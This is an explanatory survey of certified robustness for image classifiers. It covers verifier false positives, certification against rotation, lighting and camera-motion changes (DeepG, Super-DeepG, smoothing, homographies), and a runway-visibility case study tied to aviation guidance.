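For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger. However, the test used only about 100 images per network, and most networks trained to resist attacks did not fit the pattern.

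Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radii for training images and test images. This supports using a sample to predict how often a network will be robust at new images of the same kind. Predicting which images it will be robust at is harder. The rank correlation between two networks' radii for the same images averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that both networks ranked the images identically. A small radius is therefore partly due to the network, not just the difficulty of the image.

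### Whether an expert would call a violation an error

We can learn little about correctness from certificates, but may learn more from counterexamples. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues asked how often an expert would accept the network's new answer on a counterexample. If a network changes its answer from 0 to 6 on an image that could be either, the verifier reports a violation, but an expert would see no mistake. The researchers call this a false positive.

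They ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with three networks for each dataset. The radii were 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. Because checking thousands of counterexamples by hand was impractical, they replaced the expert with a group of other networks, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They accepted a label if about 30 per cent of the group predicted it.

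The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9 per cent for MNIST and 1.95 per cent for CIFAR-10, but these match only the first network in each set, at radius 0.03. Across all the networks and radii, the rates are 5.7 and 3.4 per cent. The researchers then checked the counterexamples for those first two networks by hand. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 supposed errors were false positives. That makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4 per cent, although the paper prints 12.86. On CIFAR-10, the hand check found 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, or 5.7 per cent.

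A change of 0.03 is too faint to turn one digit into another, so most of the false positives on MNIST probably come from images that were already ambiguous. Afzal and colleagues therefore tried a looser specification, which lets the network give any label that the group of networks accepts for the original image. On the first MNIST network, the false-positive rate fell to 3.2 per cent and the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307. But this specification depends on nine other networks, and the hand check had already found mistakes in their output.

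At these small radii, roughly nine in ten of the hand-checked violations were real errors, so a counterexample is fairly good evidence that the network makes a mistake near that image.

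## Rotated, shifted and re-lit images, 2018 to 2026: proving properties over angles instead of pixels

A slight tilt of the camera or a passing cloud can change an image's pixels far more than the perturbations in most of the competition's benchmarks, without changing the correct label. Since 2018, several groups have proved that a network gives the same label for every angle, shift or brightness in a stated range, so they don't need a norm ball to describe the images.

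### Why a ball is the wrong shape

When a sharp black-and-white edge shifts by one pixel, some pixels change by 1, from black to white or white to black, so the smallest L-infinity ball around the original that includes the shifted image also includes every possible image. Even a half-pixel shift turns some pixels mid-grey and requires a radius of 0.5, which is too large for any network to be robust on all ten digits.

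Brightening an image by adding the same amount, from 0 to 0.1, to every pixel produces a line of images. The smallest ball around the original that contains this line has radius 0.1 and hundreds of dimensions, and in nearly all the images in that ball, some pixels get brighter while others get darker. A network may classify every image on the line correctly but misclassify others in the ball, so a verifier that checks the ball may report a counterexample that no uniform change of brightness could produce.

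Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, argued that existing definitions of robustness could not capture changes such as rotation, shifting and re-lighting. They compared two altered versions of an MNIST digit, one brightened and one with random noise. The brightened digit was easy to read but further from the original (17.16) than the noisy one (16.02), whose label was less clear. Any ball around the original that includes the brightened digit therefore also includes the noisy one.

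They proposed a different property. Write g(x, κ) for the image that results from changing x by an amount κ, which may be an angle, a shift or several such numbers together. The network is robust at x over a range B if

f(g(x, κ)) = f(x) for every κ in B.

Robustness to rotation, shifting or re-lighting is local robustness with the ball replaced by the set of images that the change can produce. To verify it, Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote the transformation and the network as one set of linear constraints, with yes-or-no variables for choices such as which shift to apply. A standard solver then searched for a counterexample. Because they allowed only whole-pixel shifts, they also put a small L-infinity ball around each shifted image to approximate fractional shifts.

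They tested a network with 1,481 units on 100 digits that it classified correctly, giving the solver 200 seconds per digit. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, the solver settled 63 digits and found none robust. For the smallest changes in brightness and contrast, it settled all 100 and found 2 robust. The network was clearly fragile, though some counterexamples may be due to the extra ball rather than the transformation. Some of the figures conflict. Seven digits were robust to enlargement by any factor from 2 to 9, yet for factors from 2 to 7 the solver found only 2 robust and left 3 undecided.

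Whole-pixel shifts don't need a verifier. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, ran networks on every possible shift, which took about a second. Angles can't all be tested this way because there are infinitely many. As Mohapatra and colleagues point out, a network that is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees may still be wrong somewhere in between.

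### One pixel of a rotated digit

In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that most later work builds on or competes with. Their program, DeepG, works as follows:

1. Choose a range of angles, and cut it into slices if it is wide.
2. Write the value of each pixel in the rotated image as a function of the angle.
3. Calculate this value at some sample angles, and fit one straight line below the samples and another above them.
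4. Move the lines apart until they are certain to enclose the value at every angle in the slice.
5. Pass the lines for all pixels to an ordinary verifier.

The DeepG paper illustrates this with the pixel at position (5, 1) in an image of an MNIST digit. The coordinates start at the centre of the image, and neighbouring pixels are 2 units apart. To find the pixel's value after a 45-degree rotation, DeepG applies the inverse transform, which turns the position back by 45 degrees to the point (2.83, 4.24) in the original image.

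No pixel lies exactly at that point, so DeepG uses bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding pixels and gives closer ones more weight. Here the weights are 57 per cent for the pixel at (3, 5), 35 per cent for (3, 3), 5 per cent for (1, 5) and 3 per cent for (1, 3). The weighted average is about 0.30.

The next step samples the value at five angles between 0 and 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians). Standard software for linear problems then finds the line that stays at or below all five samples with the smallest average gap. This line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle in radians.

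| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Lowered line, 0.97 − 0.90φ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The fitted line is not yet a valid lower bound. At angle 0 its height is 1.07, but no pixel can be brighter than 1. At 45 degrees its height is 0.36, and the pixel's value is only 0.30.

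To correct the line, DeepG must bound how far the line exceeds the pixel's value at any angle, including angles that weren't sampled. It uses a Lipschitz constant, here a limit on how fast the gap between the two can change as the angle changes. Suppose the line is 0.05 too high at the middle of an interval that extends 0.01 radians to each side, and the gap can change by at most 2 per radian. Then the line is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.07 too high anywhere in the interval.

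DeepG calculates such a limit for each interval and keeps splitting the intervals with the highest limits until the answer is precise enough. In the example, the largest excess it finds is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a sound lower bound for the whole slice. It constructs the upper line in the same way.

As in linear bound propagation, the lines are more useful than a separate range for each pixel because they preserve the relationship between pixels. If a white stripe one pixel wide moves right by a distance s between 0 and 1, the pixel it is leaving has the value 1 − s and the pixel it is entering has the value s, so the verifier can derive that their sum is always 1.

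### What DeepG could prove

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with an earlier method that gives the verifier only a range for each pixel. For each row below, they trained a separate network on images altered in the same way as in the test. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing, and shearing slants an image.

| Dataset | Allowed change | Certified with ranges | Certified with DeepG |
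|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shift up to 2 pixels each way | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | scaling 5%, rotation 5°, brightness and contrast | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | scaling up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

These are shares of the images that each network classified correctly, so they are higher than certified accuracy. The network in the fifth row had an accuracy of 71.2 per cent, so its certified accuracy was about 62.5 per cent. The low figure in the third row is probably due more to the verifier than to the network, since 100 random changes per image produced no mistakes.

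The NeurIPS conference published the paper, and its review summary described the work as apparently the first that could verify non-trivial combinations of such changes (NeurIPS, 2019).

In an experiment by Balunović and colleagues, training an MNIST network for norm-ball robustness barely protected it against small shifts. They trained the same network in several ways and tested it on shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. With ordinary training, random shifts caused a mistake on 52 per cent of images. With DiffAI, which trains networks to be provably robust in L-infinity balls, the figure was 51 per cent. Adding shifted images to ordinary training reduced mistakes to 4 per cent.

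Training against pixel noise still helped when combined with training on shifted images. DeepG certified 46.5 per cent of images for the network trained on shifted images alone, and 77 per cent for the one also trained against adversarial noise. Balunović and colleagues had expected some benefit, because the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds on a pixel's value affects the verifier in the same way as noise.

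DeepG could also handle fairly large networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 units, it certified 91.1 per cent of images for rotations of up to 2 degrees, but the verifier took nearly nine minutes per image.

### Lighting as extra layers

Mohapatra and colleagues took another approach in a program called Semantify-NN. They wrote the change itself as a few extra layers and put these in front of the network. If brightness changes by b and contrast by c, a pixel x becomes

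y = (1 + c)x + b,

cut off at 0 and 1. Two ReLU units can do the cutting off, since ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1) is 0 when y is negative, 1 when y is above 1, and y in between.

The enlarged network takes two numbers, b and c, as its input, and its extra layers store the original image as constants. Any verifier that handles norm balls can then check a ball around b = 0, c = 0, whose two dimensions are familiar photographic quantities instead of pixel values.

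This made a large difference for colour. Mohapatra and colleagues measured how far they could change the hue of CIFAR-10 images, in degrees around the colour wheel, before the proof failed. For one network, they could certify an average of 0.2 degrees with an ordinary L-infinity ball and 1.7 degrees with a separate range for each pixel. The extra layers raised this to 21 degrees, and cutting the hue range into slices raised it to 58. A search found actual mistakes at an average of 87 degrees, which left little room for improvement.

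Rotation was harder because each original pixel affects a given rotated pixel only within a very small range of angles. Without slices, the method certified 0.6 degrees on one MNIST network and less than 0.01 degrees on the CIFAR-10 networks. Good results would have taken about 40,000 slices, so Mohapatra and colleagues found a way to share most of the calculation between slices. They then certified an average of 46 degrees on the MNIST network, and a search found mistakes at 51. On a CIFAR-10 network they certified 11 degrees, and the search found mistakes at 31.

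They also proved that slices are sometimes unavoidable. When a verifier of this type proves a property for a set of images in one pass, the proof also covers all mixtures of those images, such as the average of two of them. A mixture need not look like a rotated digit; the average of an upright 1 and a 1 lying on its side, for example, is a cross. If some mixtures belong to another class, the verifier cannot prove the property in one pass for a network that labels them correctly. As with norm balls, the verifier has to cover a convenient shape that includes unintended images.

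### More lines or thinner slices

There are two ways to make this shape smaller. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, used two lines above each pixel's value and two below it. The pixel in the DeepG example stays close to 1 at first and then falls quickly, so a nearly flat line and a steep one fit over its curve much better than a single line does. Two lines below help with a pixel whose value falls and then rises again, but not with this one, because the enclosed region has to be convex (it can't have dents).

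Batten and colleagues tested this on 50 MNIST images, with 30 minutes per image and no slices. On a small convolutional network, adding the second line raised the share of images certified from 20 to 48 per cent for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0 to 10 per cent for scaling by a factor of up to 1.3. The average time for rotation fell from 24 to 17 minutes because the tighter bounds let the verifier finish more cases.

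The benefit was smaller on the problems from the DeepG paper, which use slices. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Batten and colleagues certified 92.9 per cent of the correctly classified images, compared with DeepG's 87.8 per cent. Part of the gain came from a stronger verifier, which reached 90.8 per cent with single lines. On CIFAR-10, with small rotations and shearing, the stronger verifier raised the share from 54.2 to 65.0 per cent, and the second line added only one more point.

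In April 2026, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, chose the other option: keeping single lines and using thinner slices. *Certified geometric robustness* presents Super-DeepG, their rewrite of DeepG that lets a graphics processor handle all the pixels at once.

DeepG had two slow steps. The first was fitting each pixel's line by solving a separate optimisation problem. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best line must touch at least one sample, so Super-DeepG uses a formula to calculate the best line through each sample and keeps the one with the smallest average gap. The second slow step was splitting intervals repeatedly to find how far to move the line. Super-DeepG instead divides the slice into many equal intervals from the start and checks them all together.

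The table shows certified accuracy on the first 100 test images, with the average time per image.

| Dataset and change | Slice | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 6° | 86%, 48 s | 86%, 1.1 s |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 1° | 98%, 211 s | 98%, 0.4 s |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 0.2 pixels | 98%, 461 s | 98%, 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 1° | 65%, 2,390 s | 65%, 7.6 s |
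| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 1% | 69%, 248 s | 75%, 0.8 s |

The largest speed-up is more than 500-fold, but some of it comes from the hardware. Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor, while DeepG can't use one and ran on an ordinary processor that was slower than the one in the original paper.

Thinner slices also improved the results more than extra lines. For the MNIST rotations, two lines per side with slices of 6 degrees certified 91 of the 100 images. With single lines and slices of 1 degree, Super-DeepG certified 98, every image the network classified correctly. Ten samples per slice were enough to fit the lines.

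Another verifier, FGV, is faster still but uses only a range for each pixel. FGV certified 94 per cent of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees on an MNIST network trained specifically for it, taking about two milliseconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 network without such training, it certified at most 23 per cent for rotations of up to 10 degrees, however thin the slices, while Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent.

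Larger images remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG used 500 slices and certified 18 of the first 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per image. The network classified 59 of the 100 images correctly, so most of its correct answers have no certificate.

### A guarantee with a margin of error

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) obtained results for full-sized photographs by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their method, transformation-specific smoothing, uses a "smoothed classifier" that makes many random variations of each image, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If one label leads by a large enough margin, a small change to the image can't alter the result.

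For brightness, the random variations are changes of brightness, which works well because two successive changes are equivalent to one larger change. The same is true of blur, but not quite of rotation. Rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30 degrees, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again.

Li and colleagues therefore use random pixel noise for rotations, in four steps:

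1. Make copies of the image at many evenly spaced angles (556 in one CIFAR-10 setting).
2. Calculate an upper limit M on the L2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest copy.
3. Run the network on up to 10,000 noisy versions of each copy, to estimate an L2 radius R within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change.
4. If every copy gets the right label and R is always greater than M, certify the whole range.

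The rotated images form a curved path, and the certificate covers it with many small L2 balls.

Unlike DeepG's guarantee, this one applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the original network many times per image, and not to the original network on its own. It also depends on random samples, so a certificate can be wrong. Li and colleagues set the probability of this at 0.1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues rejected smoothing because they wanted guarantees with no element of chance.

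In return, smoothing works at a much larger scale. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Li and colleagues achieved 70.0 per cent certified accuracy for brightness changes of up to 40 per cent, and 61.4 per cent for brightness and contrast together. An ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, but an attacker who could choose the brightness and contrast reduced its accuracy to zero.

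The results for geometric changes were less impressive. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 30.4 per cent for rotations of up to 30 degrees and 26.4 per cent for scaling of up to 30 per cent. Under the strongest scaling attack that Li and colleagues tried, the ordinary network still classified 49.8 per cent of photographs correctly, compared with only 36.4 per cent for the smoothed classifier. A better attack might lower the ordinary network's score, but on this evidence certification reduced accuracy considerably.

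### The label, the border and the starting image

All these methods assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the range. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network that gives the same answer at every angle must be wrong about one of them. A road-sign arrow that means "right" means "straight ahead" after a quarter turn counterclockwise. As with norm balls, a perfect classifier fails the test if the range is too wide, and the proof doesn't identify where the correct label changes.

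But the assumption is much easier to check for a rotation than for a ball. A person can view the rotated versions of a digit in order, from one end of the range to the other, but nobody can look through a 784-dimensional ball. An engineer can also choose a range such as 10 degrees for a physical reason, for example because the camera mount can't tilt any further, while a radius of 8/255 has no such basis. Where the label does stay the same, the one-line argument of Mangal and colleagues still works with the range of angles in place of the ball.

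Proving properties over angles does not improve coverage of new images. The rotated versions of one handwritten 6 form a curve, which has no volume, so another person's 6 will practically never lie on it. On small networks, a fast program such as Super-DeepG could certify each new image as it arrives, but the certified answer could still be wrong, as with norm balls.

The researchers also have to decide how to fill the parts of an image that a rotation or shift leaves empty, where a real camera would record whatever was next to the scene. After a rotation, Mohapatra and colleagues fill the empty corners by extending the pixels at the border. Li and colleagues black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes about a fifth of a square picture. For shifts, they fill the gap with a mirror image of the picture, because their formula doesn't work with black.

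Two certificates for "rotation up to 10 degrees" can cover different images because the methods interpolate pixels differently. DeepG and Super-DeepG use the bilinear formula, while Mohapatra and colleagues weight pixels by their straight-line distance. Lighting formulas also differ, since Semantify-NN cuts off pixel values at 0 and 1, as an image file does, while the smoothing method's formula allows values outside that range.

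A small norm ball around every transformed image can cover some of these differences. Kouvaros and Lomuscio added one for this purpose, and Li and colleagues tried something similar. On CIFAR-10, they certified 70.2 per cent of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 10 per cent. Allowing any further change of up to 0.05 in L2 distance lowered this to 64.2 per cent. A ball this small can cover rounding and slight differences in interpolation, but not an image corner filled with the wrong scenery.

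All these formulas also treat the scene as a flat picture that someone turns, stretches or brightens. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that these formulas can't represent how perspective changes when a camera moves through space.

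## A runway camera, 2026: camera movement, and what aviation authorities ask for

From an aircraft on approach, the near end of a runway looks wider than the far end and widens faster as the aircraft gets closer. Rotating, stretching or slanting a flat picture cannot reproduce this change, because each keeps the ratio between the two widths the same.

Durand and colleagues extended the two-dimensional methods to cover changes of this kind, and tried the result on networks from the verification competition and on a network that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is in view. Durand and Gariel work for Joby Aviation, which develops electric aircraft. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who wrote the 2018 paper on rotation and lighting, work for the verification company Safe Intelligence.

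### One formula for a flat scene

A pixel records the light arriving from one direction but not how far that light has travelled, so one photograph is usually not enough to work out what a camera would see after moving. When the camera moves sideways, a nearby post shifts across the picture more than a distant tree, and this may reveal something the post was hiding.

The problem goes away if everything in view lies on one flat surface and the engineer knows where that surface is. The direction then determines the distance, so every pixel in the new view corresponds to a point in the old view that a program can calculate. This correspondence is called a homography. It keeps straight lines straight but lets parallel lines converge. For a pixel at (u, v) in the new image, the matching point (u₀, v₀) in the original is

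u₀ = (a₁u + a₂v + a₃) / (a₇u + a₈v + a₉)

v₀ = (a₄u + a₅v + a₆) / (a₇u + a₈v + a₉)

The nine numbers depend on the camera's focal length, how it moved and turned, and where the surface lies. The denominator accounts for depth, and is always 1 in the formulas for rotating, stretching or slanting a picture.

If the camera turns on the spot, distance doesn't matter, and the formula holds for any scene, flat or not. An example is yaw, a turn to the left or right. Measure pixel positions from the centre of the image and write f for the focal length in pixels. After a yaw of ψ,

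u₀ = f × (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

v₀ = f × v / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

With f = 100 and a yaw of 5 degrees, the centre pixel takes its value from a point 8.7 pixels to its right. This shift is 9.8 pixels for the pixel 30 to the right of centre and 9.3 for the pixel 30 to the left. Heights also change, because a pixel 30 above the centre line takes its value from a height of 30.9 on the right side and 29.3 on the left. Objects therefore look slightly shorter on the right and slightly taller on the left.

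### What the two-dimensional method was missing

Durand and colleagues kept Batten and colleagues' method of enclosing each pixel's value between straight lines. The method needs a limit on how fast the value can change, and the old limits don't apply to a fraction whose denominator varies.

They therefore worked out new limits for each type of camera movement. For yaw, the matching point moves sideways at a rate of

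f(f² + u²) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)²

pixels per radian. In the example, the rate for the pixel 30 to the right rises from 1.90 pixels per degree at the start to 2.02 at 5 degrees. Durand and colleagues prove that the highest rate in any range of angles occurs at one of at most three angles, so the program only has to check those. It then combines this rate with the steepest difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

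They also had to exclude angles at which the denominator is zero. The example pixel reaches this point at 73 degrees, where it points at right angles to the original camera, which could not have recorded anything in that direction. In their tests, these angles all lay between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the ranges they wanted to certify.

A small mistake in such a limit can make a proof false. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected the code for Batten and colleagues' method, which had left out the line's own slope when calculating the limit. If the limit is too low, the program may not shift the line far enough, and the line may cut through values that the pixel takes.

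The new program is also faster than the old one on ordinary rotations. For a range of 5 degrees, it computed the lines for an MNIST image in 7 seconds instead of 88, and for a CIFAR-10 image in 99 seconds instead of 910.

### Six movements, three datasets

Durand and colleagues took 100 test images from each of three datasets and varied one quantity at a time. Roll turns the camera about the direction it is facing, and pitch tilts it up or down. The table gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly and that the verifier certified over the whole range.

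| Camera movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Only pitch, yaw and forward movement involve true perspective here. Under the assumptions of the tests, roll rotates the picture, sideways movement slants it, and vertical movement stretches it.

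The slant appears because the formulas treat the picture as if it lay flat on the ground in front of a camera that looks towards the horizon. This suits road markings and runways. But when a car moves sideways past an upright sign facing it, the sign shifts across the image without slanting. The results for movement in metres therefore apply to signs painted on the road rather than upright ones.

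The angles also depend on the focal length, which Durand and colleagues had to choose because the MNIST digits were not photographed from a known distance. They picked one that gave reasonable-looking changes. The smallest excluded angle, 72 degrees, implies a field of view about 36 degrees wide. With that field of view, a yaw of 5 degrees moves the picture by about 13 per cent of its width, or nearly four pixels for an MNIST digit.

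With larger angles, the share of certified MNIST images drops quickly.

| Yaw up to | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Some of this decline is probably due to the network, since at 10 degrees the picture moves by more than seven pixels, enough to push part of many digits out of the frame. The method also contributes, because Durand and colleagues did not divide the range into slices, which they mention as the usual remedy.

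As with rotation, the program has to fill the part of the image that the original photograph doesn't cover. For CIFAR-10 and a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, the certified share was 34 per cent with black filling and 42 per cent with the picture reflected at its border. At 5 degrees, the figures were 7 and 9 per cent.

### Not proved, or shown to fail

The verifier ran 600 times, once for each combination of image and movement, and 178 of those runs timed out without an answer. The network may be robust in some of those cases, so the zeros for traffic signs do not mean that it failed on every sign.

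The other 422 runs finished without a certificate, but that doesn't establish a failure. In some, the network may have misread the original image. In the rest, the verifier found a counterexample in the region between the lines, where it can vary each pixel a little independently of the others. That region contains every image the camera movement can produce, but also images that no camera movement would produce. To show a real failure, someone has to compute the image at a particular angle and run the network on it. Durand and colleagues report no such test, so their results don't fully support their conclusion that the networks can be "highly vulnerable" to these movements.

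The traffic-sign network may well be fragile anyway. It comes from the competition, where no tool could prove any of the sign instances and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for most of them. But those counterexamples were small changes to individual pixels. A network sensitive to such changes can fail this test because of the gap between the lines, even if it would answer correctly at every camera angle.

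Timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. Under yaw, the verifier certified 7 per cent of images for the basic CIFAR-10 network, with one timeout, and 6 per cent for a wider network, with 50 timeouts. The wider network's true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 56 per cent.

### Is the runway visible?

For their case study, Durand and colleagues trained a classifier on LARD, a dataset of pictures from landing approaches. The classifier detects whether the runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue the approach or go around for another attempt. They shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels so that a verifier could handle the network.

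A picture counted as "visible" if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and "not visible" if it covered less than one, and pictures in between were left out. The network classified 594 of the 656 test pictures correctly, or 90.5 per cent. It missed the runway in 26 of the 187 pictures that showed one and reported a runway in 36 of the 469 that didn't.

The verifier then checked only the pictures that the network had classified correctly. It certified 16 per cent of them for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1 degree.

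The first figure is surprisingly low. If a camera 100 metres above flat ground rises by 10 centimetres, the picture stretches vertically by 0.1 per cent, and no point in a 32-pixel image moves by more than about 0.016 pixels. Even at the sharpest possible edge, this would change a pixel's value by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the competition tests, the lines could lie up to 0.01 further from the true value than necessary. If Durand and colleagues used the same tolerance here, it may have affected the result almost as much as the camera movement did. They also did not train the network to be robust, which they recommend as the next step.

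The labels leave out runways of 1 to 25 pixels, but on every real approach the runway passes through that range as it grows from a speck to a size that counts as visible. The correct answer changes somewhere in that range, and neither the training nor the proofs cover it.

### Scenes that aren't flat

To compute how a room full of objects looks from a given position, a program needs the distance to everything in it. These distances usually come from a point cloud, a list of points in space with their colours. The program projects every point onto the image and gives each pixel the colour of the point nearest the camera among those that land on it.

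Hu, Liu and colleagues created the MetaRoom dataset for this purpose in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (2022). It contains 20 ordinary indoor objects, each on a small table in a simulated room, with points 2.5 millimetres apart and 120 test views.

A standard network, ResNet-50, recognised 88.3 per cent of the objects from the original camera positions. The figure fell to 63.3 per cent when an object counted only if the network was right at all of the 100 sideways positions tried within 5 centimetres of the original. These are real failures at known camera positions, although the room is simulated.

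To get a guarantee, they used smoothing, as Li and colleagues had done for rotation and brightness, but with views from 1,000 random camera positions around the original one as the variations. Let σ be the spread of the positions, p the share of views that get the winning label, and q the share that get the runner-up. (In practice the method uses cautious estimates of both.) The label then cannot change for any movement along the same axis smaller than

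(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 10 centimetres and the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, the limit is 12.8 centimetres. To certify a movement of 10 centimetres, the winning label needs about 84 per cent of the views.

For a ResNet-50 trained on such movements, certified accuracy was 81.7 per cent for 10 centimetres forwards or backwards, 70.8 per cent for 5 centimetres sideways, 88.3 per cent for 7 degrees of roll and 96.7 per cent for 2.5 degrees of yaw. These figures are far higher than those for homographies, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds with 99 per cent confidence and applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs views from a thousand other positions to classify one picture. In the simulation, these views come from the point cloud.

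Hu and colleagues also tried smoothing on a robot arm with a camera, using ten camera positions for each answer. It improved accuracy under small movements by at most 3.5 percentage points, and they issued no certificates. The method needs a dense point cloud of the whole environment, which they acknowledge can be hard to obtain. An aircraft would need a coloured model of every airport, accurate for the weather and light at the time.

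A year later, the same group reduced the computation needed. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues add the random noise to the pixels instead of the camera position. They compute views at closely spaced positions and prove a limit on how much the views in between can differ from these. The method reached a certified accuracy of about 80 per cent with only 30 per cent of the projected images. One version needs only the points visible from a single position, which a depth camera can record, and an assumption about how much the hidden points could change the picture.

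*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) rejects smoothing for safety-critical uses because some of the certificates it produces may be false. The paper divides the camera's range of motion very finely instead of sampling it at random, then uses linear bounds and an ordinary verifier. It reports that this takes less computation than smoothing when the range is small.

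The competition's MetaRoom benchmark is a simplified version of that work with very small ranges of camera movement. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres of movement and 0.00025 degrees of rotation as examples. The proposers projected the point cloud from positions within those ranges and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The specification contains only these pixel ranges, so it is a box like an L-infinity ball, but with a different width for each pixel.

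| Method | What it needs | Typical range | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homography | one image and the position of a flat surface | up to 5° or 1 m | certain |
| Camera-motion smoothing | coloured point cloud | 5 to 10 cm, 2.5 to 7° | 99% confidence |
| MetaRoom benchmark | pixel ranges from a point cloud | 0.00001 m, 0.00025° | certain |

### How far a real camera moves

An airliner landing at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels a metre between two frames of ordinary video and covers the MetaRoom distance in a third of a microsecond. If the 56 pixels across a MetaRoom image spanned 60 degrees, a rotation of 0.00025 degrees would move the picture by about one four-thousandth of a pixel.

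None of these ranges covers a vehicle's journey, but some could cover uncertainty about the camera's position or angle. Ranges of a few degrees or centimetres are useful when a bracket may bend by a degree or a mechanic may refit a camera a few millimetres from its old position. The MetaRoom ranges are too small even for this, because no bracket on a vehicle holds a camera that steady. They make good test problems for verifiers, and α,β-CROWN left at most two of them unsolved in 2026, but a proof over such a range has almost no practical meaning.

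Covering the last three kilometres of an approach would take a chain of 30,000 certificates if each covered 10 centimetres, and each would have to be centred on a picture whose correct label somebody knows. They would cover only one straight path to one runway in one kind of light. Aircraft also turn and tilt while they move, and Durand and colleagues varied only one quantity at a time.

### Robustness in the guidance

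To follow current aviation recommendations, Durand and colleagues chose a low-criticality task in which the network only informs a pilot. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

EASA's concept paper, now in its second issue, is for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with one (Level 2), and one of its worked examples is a visual landing guidance system. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval.

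EASA lists "ensuring robustness and absence of 'unintended behaviour'" among the challenges that the guidelines address. It lists the correctness and completeness of the data, and the uncertainty that machine learning brings, as separate challenges. Robustness is therefore one part of a larger safety argument. A company that had proved its runway classifier stable would still have to show, with representative pictures, that the classifier recognises runways.

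International standards define robustness similarly. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compares the definitions in several ISO and IEC documents. The most widely accepted one describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. By this definition, the runway classifier would be robust to a camera tilt if it were right on 90.5 per cent of pictures both before and after the tilt, whether or not that level is good enough.

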